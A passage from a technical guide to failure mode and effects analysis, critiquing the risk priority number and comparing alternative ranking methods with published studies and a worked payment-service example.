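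Wheeler goes further, calling RPN values complete nonsense and saying that teams who credit the number with their success are deluding themselves. That is a little too strong, because the RPN never ranks two failures in the wrong order when one is at least as bad on every scale and worse on one. A worksheet with many such pairs will therefore come out in roughly the right order, but teams could have ranked those pairs without the RPN.

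### When multiplying is legitimate

Multiplication is the right operation when the factors are real quantities with a true zero. For example, the expected yearly cost of a failure is the number of times it happens in a year, multiplied by the share of those failures that the checks miss and by the money lost each time one gets through.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer at the payment company puts a wrong address into a configuration file once every two years, the checks miss half of these mistakes, and an outage costs $200,000. The average loss is 0.5 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $50,000 a year. If the rounding error happens every day, always gets past the checks, and costs $10 a day in replies to puzzled customers, the loss is $3,650 a year. The configuration error therefore costs about fourteen times as much as the rounding error, although its RPN was lower.

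This ranking stays the same when the units of a ratio scale change. Converting dollars to euros multiplies both results by the same factor, and counting by the month instead of the year divides both by twelve. Marichal and Mesiar cite the general result that, if the inputs are independent ratio scales and the output must also be a ratio scale, the continuous formulas that remain valid under a change of units are products of powers of the inputs. The plain product is the simplest of these.

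Flaig objects that the factors in an FMEA are not independent. A deep scratch is easier to see than a light one, for example, so detection depends on severity. With real probabilities, the analyst can handle this by estimating the share of deep scratches that inspectors miss and applying it only to deep scratches. Flaig's partial remedy replaces severity and occurrence with a cost and a probability, which he rightly says can be multiplied, but then divides by 11 minus the detection rating. That rating is still ordinal, and relabelling a 9 as a 6 would change the divisor from 2 to 5 and cut the estimated loss by more than half.

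Hayes and colleagues say that a team must convert ratings into real quantities before calculating an RPN. In their example, the six levels of a scale become 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 24, so a defect at the top level counts 24 times as much as one at the bottom. The arithmetic has some basis if the system's users can explain why 24 is about right, and the slides recommend that users and developers work out the scales together. If somebody picked the figures because they spread the results out nicely, the conversion is what *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) calls "arbitrary and artificial".

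Whole-number ratings are enough in one case, when each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor and the team adds the ratings. Such ratings are logarithms, so adding them amounts to multiplying the quantities. Ciani and colleagues report that the 2018 edition of IEC 60812 includes a sum of the three ratings for scales of this kind. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes a similar method in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, in which the analyst adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, all taken from logarithmic scales. On an occurrence scale with steps of a factor of ten, a 4 means a failure a hundred times as frequent as a 2. Adding the ratings gives that difference its full weight if the other scales use the same factor, while multiplying them counts the failure as only twice as frequent.

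## How well teams find failures and agree on ratings

A better formula cannot fix a worksheet that omits a failure that later causes damage, or ratings that depend on who attended the meeting. Researchers test whether a team finds the failures that occur by comparing its list with records of real incidents. They test whether people rate failures alike by giving several people the same list and comparing their scores. A team can pass one test and fail the other. For example, six engineers may all rate a full disk 8 for severity and all forget that the backup can fail too.

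### Failures that teams miss

In 2009 Shebl and colleagues recruited two teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Each team did its own FMEA of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, from the prescription to the blood tests that guide later doses. To check the teams' understanding of the process, a researcher shadowed ward pharmacists for two weeks, spent two days in the laboratories and drew a separate flowchart. The teams' flowcharts had the same main steps and more detail, so the teams evidently understood the process.

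Their lists of failures did less well. The trust's incident database held 52 reports about the two drugs from January 2006 to January 2009, and 22 of them fell within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen of the 22 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the nine that neither team had listed, seven were omitted doses, the most common kind of report, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

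An omitted dose is an odd failure to overlook. The Department of Defense's 1980 checklist includes "no operation when it is due", and anyone who applied that item to the step "a nurse gives the dose" would have found it at once.

Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 people who had not joined the teams to review the results. Only three replied, all of them senior doctors, which is too few to measure anything. One of them still found more gaps in the lists, which left out failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight and age.

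The 13 out of 22 is also an unreliable hit rate, because 22 reports is a small sample and hospital staff report only a fraction of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one comparison in which reporting systems caught about 6% of the harmful events found in patients' records, and another in which spontaneous reports caught 1% of prescribing errors. The database could therefore misrepresent which failures are common. Under-reporting doesn't explain the gap over omitted doses, though, because staff had reported those seven times.

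The same researchers had already compared the two teams with each other in a paper from 2009. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, an essay for medical laboratories, gives the main figures:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of all RPNs | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

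Together the teams listed about 83 different failures, so each team found roughly 60% of the combined list. The small overlap also suggests that both teams missed many failures. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. The same method gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 failures, of which the two teams together found a little over half. The estimate is rough because some failures are so obvious that every team lists them, which makes it too low, and two teams may word the same failure differently, which makes it too high. The share found is close to the 13 out of 22 from the incident reports, but with so few reports that may be luck.

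Remedies can also introduce new failures. Bright, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, describe a treatment in which the patient holds a deep breath while cameras compare her skin with a stored reference surface. They began their FMEA after an error their clinic had not foreseen, and listed 57 failure modes in 16 steps. One remedy standardised the names of the stored surfaces, using "FB" for free breathing and "BH" for breath-hold. Staff later loaded the wrong surface because the two labels looked similar. They noticed in time, but the FMEA had not predicted the mistake. A team could catch some of these failures by adding a worksheet row for each action it recommends.

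### How far ratings differ

The two antibiotic teams did not agree on any of their top five failures, and one team's RPNs added up to nearly four times the other's. Most of the failures on the two lists were different, so these differences reflect both which failures each team found and how it rated them. Having teams rate the same list of failures is a more direct test of whether their ratings agree.

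Subriadi and Najwa (2020), in *The consistency analysis of failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA)*, tested agreement between two teams at an Indonesian government ministry. Each team had three people, including an IT specialist, and rated the same 37 IT risks. In the first round they used the traditional method, with three ten-point scales. Both teams had the same three risks at the top, but one team put three risks in the "very high" class and the other put seven there. For one hardware risk, the first team gave a severity rating of 6 and a detection rating of 10, while the second gave a 1 for both. The teams differed most on detection and least on occurrence.

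Subriadi and Najwa then changed the method and had the same teams rate the risks again. They cut the scales to five points and wrote separate severity descriptions for disrupted services, media attention and breaches of regulations. They sorted threat sources into people, processes and technology, built training into the procedure and set a 90-minute time limit. They also dropped the detection rating, so the RPN became severity times occurrence. The teams finished in 40 and 30 minutes. Both gave the top score of 25 to the same risk, a network connection that failed almost every day. The correlation between the two teams' RPNs rose from 0.848 to 0.937.

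This is weaker evidence for the new method than it looks. The teams had seen the same risks before, which Subriadi and Najwa acknowledge as a limitation, and so many things changed at once that nobody can tell which changes helped. Some of the improvement may also come from the shorter scale, since two people can differ by nine points on a ten-point scale but only four on a five-point scale. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one team's scores are all twice the other's. When most risks score low, a single risk that both teams give the maximum score can also raise the correlation by itself.

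Dropping the rating that people disagree about most is bound to improve agreement, but the score then ignores how easily a failure would be detected. Subriadi and Najwa argue that the ministry had no monitoring tools, so its detection ratings were guesses. If the payment company also dropped detection, the expired certificate would score 8 × 4 = 32 and the backup that cannot be restored would score 9 × 3 = 27. The certificate would rank higher even though it sets off thirty daily alarms and nobody would notice the problem with the backup. The ministry's new worksheet still has a column that describes the controls, so the information is available outside the score.

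Detection ratings are also a problem in radiotherapy. Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, analysed a treatment in which the beam fires only while a metal marker inside the patient is in the planned position. Three medical physicists rated 96 failure modes, and three radiation therapists, the staff who operate the machine, rated 47 of them. The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which approaches 1 when all the raters give each failure nearly the same score and is near 0 when their scores for one failure are no more alike than their scores for different failures. Koh and colleagues class anything below 0.5 as low agreement.

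Among the physicists, agreement on severity was high in all seven stages of the treatment, from 0.83 to 0.95. Agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.89 for occurrence and from 0.58 to 0.95 for detection. When the therapists' scores were included, agreement on detection fell from 0.95 to 0.39 for the test of whether the method suits the patient, and from 0.89 to 0.30 for the treatment itself. These coefficients are a better guide to disagreement than the range of individual RPNs, which ran from 1 to 320, because that range covers all the failure modes, and minor failures should score lower than serious ones. However, the coefficients come from only six people at a centre that had treated 15 patients with the method.

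Such differences can decide whether a team acts. Koh and colleagues used an RPN threshold of 125. One failure mode in their study was treating a patient whose marker had moved further than the protocol allows. The physicists' average RPN for it was 184, well above the threshold, but the average for all six raters was 120, just below it. Their detection ratings for this failure ranged from 1 to 9.

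Bright and colleagues found what at first looked like better agreement. Their first group, with six members, had several training sessions and drew up a list of failure modes, which had 165 entries after the team separated the causes and effects of each one. A second group of five colleagues rated the same list after one 30-minute meeting. The two groups' average RPNs differed significantly for only 5% of the entries, and their average severity ratings did not differ significantly for any.

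A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of comparisons even when there is no real difference, so the groups disagreed no more often than chance would produce. But with five or six raters in each group, only a very large difference would be statistically significant. The overall average was 68 for the first group and 95 for the second. Bright and colleagues had considered acting on every entry that scored above 92. In the first group's scores, 33 entries were above 92. The second group's median score was 96, so more than half of the 165 entries were above 92.

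Profession affected the ratings more than training did. When Bright and colleagues compared all the physicists with all the therapists, 12% of the RPNs differed significantly, as did 3% of the occurrence ratings, 19% of the severity ratings and 44% of the detection ratings. The physicists usually gave the higher rating. Most of the disagreements over RPNs concerned steps that only therapists carry out, and none concerned the step that only physicists carry out.

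Bright and colleagues suspect that the physicists rated detection differently because they had designed many of the clinic's checks and knew what those checks could miss. This is plausible, because rating detection requires knowledge of controls that are part of someone else's job, whereas most people can picture the harm to the patient. The data are also consistent with people finding work riskier when they don't do it themselves. Temperament may add to the spread in ratings. *Proactive risk assessment and nursing risk management in chemotherapy drugs* notes that cautious experts tend to score high and optimistic ones low.

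### Comparing ratings with recorded errors

People can agree and still be wrong, so their ratings also need to be compared with actual events. Shebl and colleagues tried to do this for the failures that appeared both on the teams' lists and in the incident database. The teams had mostly rated severity from 5 to 7, with a few 8s for major injuries, but all the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who filed the reports generally expected about one a year. Only one failure had been rated 9 for occurrence, meaning once every three or four days, and the database listed it as "rare".

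The teams may not have been as far off as this suggests. Staff who report an error know what happened to the patient, while an FMEA team has to imagine what could happen. Reports can also understate frequency. If staff report 1% of prescribing errors, an error that happens every month will be reported about once every eight years. The correlations between the teams' ratings and the reports were 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for frequency, and neither was statistically significant. However, a correlation of 0.77 would normally be significant with as few as eight pairs, so the comparison probably included only a few failures. It does not show that the ratings were unrelated to actual severity and frequency.

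Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, get round under-reporting for failures that two successive checks look for. In their clinic a physicist checks each treatment plan before it is used and again during the first week. Staff record every error that either check catches. If the failure occurs N times and each check catches the same share *c* of the errors that reach it, then:

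- the first check catches N₁ = N × *c*
- the second check catches N₂ = (N − N₁) × *c*

Dividing the second equation by the first gives N₂/N₁ = 1 − *c*. The clinic can therefore calculate how good its checks are, *c* = 1 − N₂/N₁, and how often the failure occurs, including cases nobody caught, N = N₁² ÷ (N₁ − N₂).

Over 2,358 chart checks, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two more. Each check therefore catches about 75% of these errors, and about 6% (25% of 25%) get past both. There were about 11 errors in all, so one probably went undetected. On the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's scale, these results correspond to ratings of about 6 for both occurrence and detection. An expert group from the association had estimated 4.4 for occurrence and 4.7 for detection, which correspond to errors in 0.15% of plans rather than 0.5%, and to 2%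 of errors going undetected rather than 6%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the experts' occurrence rating probably doesn't fit their clinic, but their sample is too small for them to reject the detection rating. If the second check had caught one error instead of two, the share that gets past both checks would be 1.6%, and if it had caught three, the share would be 14%. Between those two cases, the estimated number of errors would change much less, from about 9 to about 13.

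The method also assumes that the second check is as thorough as the first. If the second physicist reads faster because a colleague has already approved the plan, the formula overstates how well the checks work and understates how often the failure occurs. The clinic also has to decide what counts as an error before counting. For wrongly drawn outlines of organs, Kim and colleagues got the maximum rating of 10 for both occurrence and detection, compared with the experts' ratings of about 6 and 5, because their staff had recorded even tiny flaws that could not affect the patient.

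The same method can be used outside medicine. If two engineers at the payment company read every configuration change in turn and logged the mistakes they caught, the company could estimate how many mistakes both missed. The estimate would not cover failures that neither engineer looks for.

### Worksheets drafted by language models

Language models can fill in an FMEA worksheet much faster than a team can. In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) review research on automating the method. They argue that AI lets engineers automate parts of the analysis and apply it on a larger scale, but that its results are often hard to trace or interpret in engineering terms. This judgement is about AI in general, so a team cannot infer from it how consistently a language model would rate the same failures.

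*Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025) reports a test on a related task, in which a language model sorted more than a thousand maintenance entries about power converters into failure modes. Although technicians describe the same fault in many different words, the model grouped the entries well enough to identify a circuit breaker that kept malfunctioning. Its counts and percentages were less dependable. The study presents them as estimates for an engineer to check, and presents the model's explanations of why one turbine failed so often as hypotheses to test.

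That weakness matters for the occurrence rating, which should come from a count. A team could have the model label each log entry with a failure mode and use an ordinary program to count the labels. An engineer could then check a sample of the labels, which is much easier than checking a percentage given without its calculation.

*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) tested three language models on other engineering documents. Each model answered 52 prompts under three prompting set-ups, and the study compared the nine resulting sets of documents with an expert's work. Even in the set whose text was statistically closest to the expert's, a close reading found three recurring kinds of fault. The model came close to the expert on some tasks, but its performance on them was inconsistent. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may well do better, which is a reason to repeat the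 tests before relying on either result.

A simple test of a model's consistency would be to give it the same unrated worksheet twenty times, with the rows in a different order each time, and see how much the ratings vary. Low variation would not show that the ratings are right, because a model could give the same wrong answer every time. Twenty runs of one model are also a poor substitute for a second team, since they all draw on the same training data and may leave out the same failures. A model also cannot account for details that nobody has given it, such as the fact that the payment company's second engineer approves most changes without reading them.

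### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The clearest figures on finding more failures are for using a second team, which added about 33 failures to a list of 50 in the antibiotic study. A second team also takes a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes the same researchers' estimate that an FMEA in health care takes 96 hours of staff time on average, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. It would take less time to have two groups list failures separately, merge the lists and rate them once.

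Using incident data takes less work. The antibiotic teams would have learned about omitted doses by reading 22 reports, and Shebl and colleagues recommend giving teams incident reports and audits before they start. None of these studies compared teams with and without the data, but the seven reports are convincing evidence that it would help. Incident data help least with new technology, where teams need them most. Bright and colleagues' clinic was the first in its hospital group to use the camera system, so it had almost no incidents to learn from.

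The evidence for longer training is weak. Bright and colleagues' second group, which had the half-hour meeting, gave higher scores overall, but few of the differences on individual entries were significant. Everyone in both groups had used the technology for at least three years, so the result may not apply to beginners. The large gap between professions suggests that explaining what each check can and cannot catch would help more than further FMEA training, although none of these studies tested this.

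Clearer scales probably help with severity. Agreement on severity improved at the ministry after Subriadi and Najwa rewrote the descriptions, although they also halved the number of levels. Bright and colleagues used a general hospital scale but recommend one written for the process being analysed. Koh and colleagues used a scale written for radiotherapy, but their physicists and therapists still disagreed widely about detection. A therapist cannot learn from better wording how often a physicist's check fails, so a clinic needs counts like those that Kim and colleagues collected.

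The case for rating independently before discussion rests more on reasoning than on evidence. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Ashley and Armitage (2010) compared calculating a team's score from individual ratings with having the team agree on a score through discussion. The two procedures produced different priorities. Ashley and Armitage lean towards discussion because it brings out the reasons behind different scores, but their comparison doesn't show which set of priorities was more accurate. Koh and colleagues suggest that people rate alone first and then meet to discuss the high-risk steps and the largest disagreements, but they did not test this.

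Having people rate alone first at least preserves their disagreements, which are useful information. Bright and colleagues chose six of the entries with high RPNs for action because the raters' scores varied so much, on the assumption that a lack of agreement was itself a risk. If one engineer gives the payment company's backup a 2 for detection and another gives it a 9, perhaps knowing that nobody has ever restored a backup, the average of 5.5 represents neither view.

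## Ranking failures without the risk priority number

Once a team has agreed on its ratings, or recorded its disagreements, it has to decide what to fix first. Some alternatives to the risk priority number (RPN) use the same three ratings differently, while others need new information, such as failure rates or sums of money. The payment service's four rows are a convenient test of all these alternatives because the RPN scores both the unusable backup and the wrongly rounded receipts at 243.

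### The SOD code

The simplest replacement involves no arithmetic. The team writes each failure's severity, occurrence and detection ratings side by side, in that order, and sorts the failures from high to low.

| Failure mode | SOD code |
|---|---|
| A faulty configuration goes to all regions at once | 945 |
| A backup cannot be restored | 939 |
| A certificate expires | 842 |
| Receipts show wrongly rounded amounts | 399 |

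Sorting a spreadsheet by its three rating columns is safer than joining the ratings into one long number, because a rating of 10 has two digits and would upset the order. The order stays the same however the team renumbers its levels, as long as higher levels keep higher numbers. The rounding error also moves to the bottom, where most people would put it.

The drawback is that any difference in severity outweighs every other difference. A failure rated (9, 1, 1) comes before one rated (8, 10, 10). On the payment team's scale, an 8 and a 9 both mean that the system does not function. The team would therefore work on an outage that almost never happens, and that its checks would catch, before one that happens all the time without warning. Franceschini and Galetto object that always putting severity first is too rigid for some applications.

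The faulty configuration also ranks first in the table, ahead of the backup, only because it occurs more often, once in two years against once in five. Both have a severity of 9, so the SOD code ranks them by occurrence without using their detection ratings, where the backup is much worse. If the severity scale had one level for a few hours of lost trade and a higher one for the permanent loss of records, the backup would come first. The SOD ranking therefore depends on where the team draws the lines between levels, though not on the numbers that label them.

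The code also doesn't help a team decide when to stop working on a failure. If weekly trial restores cut the backup's detection rating from 9 to 2, its code falls only from 939 to 932, which still ranks above every failure with a severity of 8 or less.

### Action Priority

The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook for the car industry replaced the RPN with *Action Priority*, a high, medium or low priority that the team reads from a table. The table groups severity into five bands (1, 2–3, 4–6, 7–8 and 9–10) and occurrence into five (1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–10). Detection has up to four bands. The handbook assigns a priority to each combination, with the most weight on severity, less on occurrence and the least on detection. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, condensed the table, which runs over several pages, into one grid. This is the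 part for severities of 9 and 10:

| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

To look up a failure, the team finds the block for its severity, then the row for its occurrence, then the column for its detection rating.

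| Failure mode | S, O, D | Bands | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backup cannot be restored | 9, 3, 9 | 9–10, 2–3, 7–10 | High |
| A faulty configuration goes to all regions at once | 9, 4, 5 | 9–10, 4–5, 5–6 | High |
| A certificate expires | 8, 4, 2 | 7–8, 4–5, 2–4 | Medium |
| Receipts show wrongly rounded amounts | 3, 9, 9 | 2–3, 8–10, 5–10 | Medium |

At high priority, the handbook requires the team to improve its controls or document a strong justification for leaving them unchanged. At medium priority, the team should do one or the other, and at low priority it does not have to do either. *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number* (Durivage) summarizes the three levels as what the team must, should and could do. In a list of corrections to the handbook, AIAG (2020) states that the Action Priority is not reduced if the team takes no action, so a justification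 alone does not lower it.

Action Priority fixes some of the problems with acting only above a certain RPN. With a threshold of 150, a team could drop the faulty configuration from its list by arguing the detection rating down from 5 to 4. Under Action Priority, the faulty configuration stays high priority for any detection rating from 2 to 10. But the team may argue over the occurrence rating instead, because lowering it from 4 to 3 makes the priority medium. Unlike the SOD code, Action Priority can also reflect that a fix has worked. Weekly trial restores lower the backup's priority from high to low.

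Barsalou generated 10,000 combinations of ratings to test how much work the table creates. About 32% were high priority and 21% medium, while 51% had an RPN of at least 100. A team that acts only on high priorities would therefore do less work than a team with an RPN threshold of 100, and one that also acts on medium priorities would do about as much. The simulation used every rating from 1 to 10 equally often, which real teams don't. It also measured only the number of actions, so it can't show whether the table selects the right failures.

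The table's bottom row gives a low priority to any failure with an occurrence of 1, even if it has the worst possible effect and nobody could detect it. The failure rated (10, 1, 9), which falls below an RPN threshold of 100, therefore gets a low priority here too. Barsalou notes that a low occurrence rating may mean that the cause cannot happen, and in that case a low priority is right. A low priority is harder to defend if 1 means "once in a thousand years or less", as on one of the scales described earlier. In a simplified table with three levels per scale, Durivage gives a high priority to a catastrophic failure that is in the rarest class and would probably be missed by the checks, although his rarest class still means about once a year.

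A bigger problem for an IT company is that the priorities were designed for the car industry's scales. *dP-FMEA* (Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli, 2020) reproduces the industry's severity scale for manufacturing. On that scale, danger to a machine operator is a 9 or 10, and a possible shutdown of the production line is an 8. An outage at the payment service is more like a stopped production line than an injured worker. If the team rated the backup and the faulty configuration 8 for that reason, all four rows would be medium, and the table would no longer help the team choose. A company outside the car industry should probably write its own table. Its staff would have to argue about the entries, but anyone could then see what they had decided.

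Action Priority has spread nonetheless. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), the American car standard, also introduced it, and according to Barsalou the standard lets companies use either Action Priority or the RPN.

### The criticality matrix

The US military had its own table decades earlier, the *criticality matrix* of MIL-STD-1629A. Its horizontal axis shows the severity category, and its vertical axis shows either a probability level from A to E or a calculated number. The analyst writes each failure mode into its cell, and those further along the diagonal from the bottom left corner are more urgent.

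The payment team would have to adapt the categories, because wrong receipts don't cause deaths. Suppose it uses I for a permanent loss of records, II for a halt to all payments, III for a partial loss of service and IV for a nuisance. Suppose it also gives the probability levels their everyday meaning, from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely), instead of calculating each failure's share of the total as the standard does.

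| | IV | III | II | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Rounded receipts | | | |
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | Faulty configuration, expired certificate | |
| **D** | | | | Unusable backup |
| **E** | | | | |

The configuration and the certificate share a cell because the matrix has no axis for detection. The diagonal doesn't separate the four failures either, because if the team numbers the columns 1 to 4 and the rows 1 to 5 from the bottom left, each failure's column and row numbers add up to 6. Adding them would be unsound anyway, since both scales are ordinal.

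Many organisations settle such cases by assigning each cell a colour, usually red, yellow or green, which makes the result a *risk matrix*. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

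A risk matrix can misrank failures because each cell covers a range of values. Suppose a matrix rates anything that happens up to once a year as "occasional", anything more often as "frequent", and any loss between $10,000 and $100,000 as "moderate". A failure that happens 0.9 times a year and costs $90,000 each time is occasional and moderate, with an average loss of $81,000 a year. A failure that happens 1.1 times a year and costs $11,000 each time is frequent and moderate, so it gets the higher rating, although its average loss is only $12,100 a year.

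Matrices do worst when frequent failures tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Cox found that decisions based on the matrix could then be worse than random, and the blog Eight to Late (2009), explaining his proof, concludes that a team would do better to rank such risks at random. For example, suppose that probability and loss are each measured from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. A simple matrix rates a risk low if both values are below 0.5 and medium if one is above it. A failure with probability 0.4 and loss 0.35 is rated low, and the product of the two is 0.14. A failure with probability 0.6 and loss 0.15 is rated medium, but its product is only 0.09. In this example, whenever the matrix rates one failure low and another medium, it ranks the smaller risk higher.

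This extreme case is artificial, but in the payment worksheet, too, the more severe failures tend to occur less often, with severities of 9, 9, 8 and 3 next to occurrences of 3, 4, 4 and 9. The same criticism applies to Action Priority because it is a risk matrix with a third axis. It ranks a failure rated (9, 4, 2) as high priority and one rated (8, 5, 6) as medium, although the second is more frequent, much harder to detect and perhaps only slightly less severe.

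A risk matrix can be useful for starting a discussion, but people tend to treat the colour of a cell as the decision. Defenders usually argue that matrices help people communicate. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports on an oil industry debate in which practitioners told one critic, Bratvold, that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold asked why risk management should aim to be simple at all.

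### Failure rates in place of ratings

Where an analyst has data, MIL-STD-1629A replaces the probability level with a *criticality number*:

C = β × α × λ × t

- **λ** is the failure rate of the part, for example in failures per hour.
- **t** is the operating time in the same unit, or the number of operating cycles.
- **α** is the share of the part's failures that take this particular form. If the analyst has listed all of a part's failure modes, their shares add up to 1.
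- **β** is the probability that the failure mode, once it happens, leads to the loss described by its severity category.

A server's power supply might fail at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. One failure in five is a voltage surge, and half of these surges destroy the server's disks. Over 1,000 hours, the criticality number is C = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.001, so a company with a thousand such servers should expect one of them to lose its disks in that time.

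The analyst then adds up the numbers for all of a part's failure modes in the same severity category. If the power supply's other failures are shutdowns, and 5% of those destroy the disks, they contribute 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.0004, which brings the power supply's total to 0.0014.

All four factors are real quantities, so multiplying them is valid. The factor β also accounts for the chance that the payment company loses its database while the backup is bad, which the company's worksheet has no column for.

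However, the formula doesn't include severity. The analyst calculates each number within one severity category, and comparing 0.001 catastrophic losses with 0.1 minor ones requires a further judgement. DSI International, which sells software for this kind of analysis, says analysts therefore cannot use the numbers to rank critical failures in a single list. The standard's solution is to plot the numbers on the matrix, which has the weaknesses Cox described.

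The other difficulty is finding the numbers. For electronic parts, MIL-STD-1629A refers analysts to a military handbook of failure rates, but no such handbook covers engineers mistyping addresses. The standard lets analysts estimate α by judgement when they have no data, and they always estimate β by judgement. For a "probable loss", β may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1, so two careful analysts could differ by almost a factor of ten.

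### Expected cost

All four failures can be compared by expected yearly cost, which was worked out earlier for two of them. The figures are again invented, with a new estimate for the receipts. A backup goes bad about once in five years, and if nobody notices, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the company loses its database while relying on that backup, so the expected number of such losses is 0.02 a year. The rounding error happens every day, but if it gets through, only about 100 cases a year are noticeable enough to make a customer write in.

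| Failure mode | Times a year | Share that gets past the checks | Cost each time | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backup cannot be restored | 0.02 | 0.9 | $5,000,000 | $90,000 |
| A faulty configuration goes to all regions at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| A certificate expires | 0.5 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Receipts show wrongly rounded amounts | 100 | 0.9 | $20 | $1,800 |

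The backup and the receipts have the same RPN, but the backup's expected cost is fifty times as high. The table also shows which differences are too small to matter, such as the $200 between the certificate and the receipts.

The loss of records ranks first only if it is likely enough, and the company has no good way of measuring that probability. In the fault tree described earlier, the company lost its records once in 500 years. At that rate the expected cost is only $10,000, and the faulty configuration ranks first by a wide margin. A team can see when the order could change by writing down a low and a high estimate for each figure. If the ranges overlap, it should treat the order as uncertain.

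Averages also don't show the size of the worst loss. A small company might survive losing $90,000 every year but go bankrupt if it lost $5 million at once. Some consequences of failure have no agreed price, such as an injury or a breach of a law that the company must obey whatever the fine.

Expressing losses in money lets the team compare the cost of a failure with the cost of preventing it, which ratings don't allow. Suppose weekly trial restores cost $10,000 a year and reduce the share of bad backups that go unnoticed from 0.9 to 0.05, saving $85,000 a year. Printing the receipt total from the payment record might take a programmer one afternoon, cost $500 and save $1,800 a year. Both are worth doing, and it may well make sense to fix the receipts first because that is quicker. Cox argues that the categories of a risk matrix cannot support this kind of allocation. An RPN can't either,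 because neither includes the price of the remedy.

### Ranking by order alone

If a team has only ordinal ratings and no money figures, it can try to avoid arithmetic altogether. Franceschini and Galetto proposed a method in 2001 that uses only comparisons. The team gives each of the three scales an importance from 1 to 10, and then works out a *risk priority code* for each failure:

1. Turn each importance upside down by subtracting it from 11, so an importance of 10 becomes 1 and an importance of 1 becomes 10.
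2. For each scale, take the larger of this number and the failure's rating.
3. Take the smallest of the three results.

An unimportant scale produces a high number in the second step, whatever the rating, so it rarely determines the result of the third. If all three scales have an importance of 10, the code is the lowest of the three ratings. The faulty configuration then gets 4, the backup and the receipts get 3, and the certificate gets 2. The method breaks ties by counting how many of a failure's ratings are above the tied code. The backup and the receipts each have two 9s, so they remain tied, as they were with the RPN.

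The team can break this tie by changing the importances to 10 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 1 for detection. The backup, the configuration and the certificate then all get 6, and the receipts get 3. The tie-break puts the backup first because it has two ratings above 6 and the other two have one each. This order is reasonable, but the team got it by choosing importances that produce it.

The same happens in Franceschini and Galetto's example, which ranks four failure modes of a vehicle's cooling fan under four sets of importances. Each failure mode comes first under one of the sets. Franceschini and Galetto present this flexibility as an advantage, because different products call for different priorities. But the choice of importances can then matter more than the ratings, so a team should settle the importances before it sees the results.

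The method also assumes, as Franceschini and Galetto state, that the same level means the same degree of danger on every scale. A detection rating of 4 has to be as alarming as a severity rating of 4, or taking the smaller of the two makes no sense. If the payment team renumbered detection so that the configuration's 5 became a 3, the configuration would lose its lead, even though the checks would be just as good as before. The method is therefore sound when somebody has matched the three scales level by level, which most teams have never tried to do.

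### Comparing failures with one another

People often find it easier to say which of two failures is worse than to rate either of them. *Pairwise comparison based failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (Kulcsár, Csiszér and Abonyi, 2020) describes a way to turn such comparisons into ratings. The FMEA team compares every pair of failures on one scale at a time and records the difference, from 0 (equal) to 9 (extreme). A failure's position is the average of its differences from all the failures in the set, including a 0 for itself. If any of the failures already has a rating, that rating anchors the results to the usual ten-point scale. If none has, the method adds 5 to every position, which puts the set around the middle of the scale.

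Suppose the payment team says that an unusable backup is 2 points more severe than a faulty configuration and 7 points more severe than a wrong receipt, and that the configuration is 5 points more severe than the receipt. Counting each failure's difference from itself as 0, the averages are 3 for the backup, 1 for the configuration and −4 for the receipt. If the receipt keeps its severity of 3, all three averages move up by 7, which gives the backup a 10 and the configuration an 8. Both had a 9 on the original scale.

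The method can also catch contradictions. These three answers are consistent because 2 plus 5 is 7. If the team had put the backup only 3 points above the receipt, the method would flag the mismatch and show which comparisons are worth repeating. Consistent answers can still be wrong. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 28 on each scale for 8 failures to 1,225 for 50. Kulcsár and colleagues suggest comparing four new failures with three or four familiar ones.

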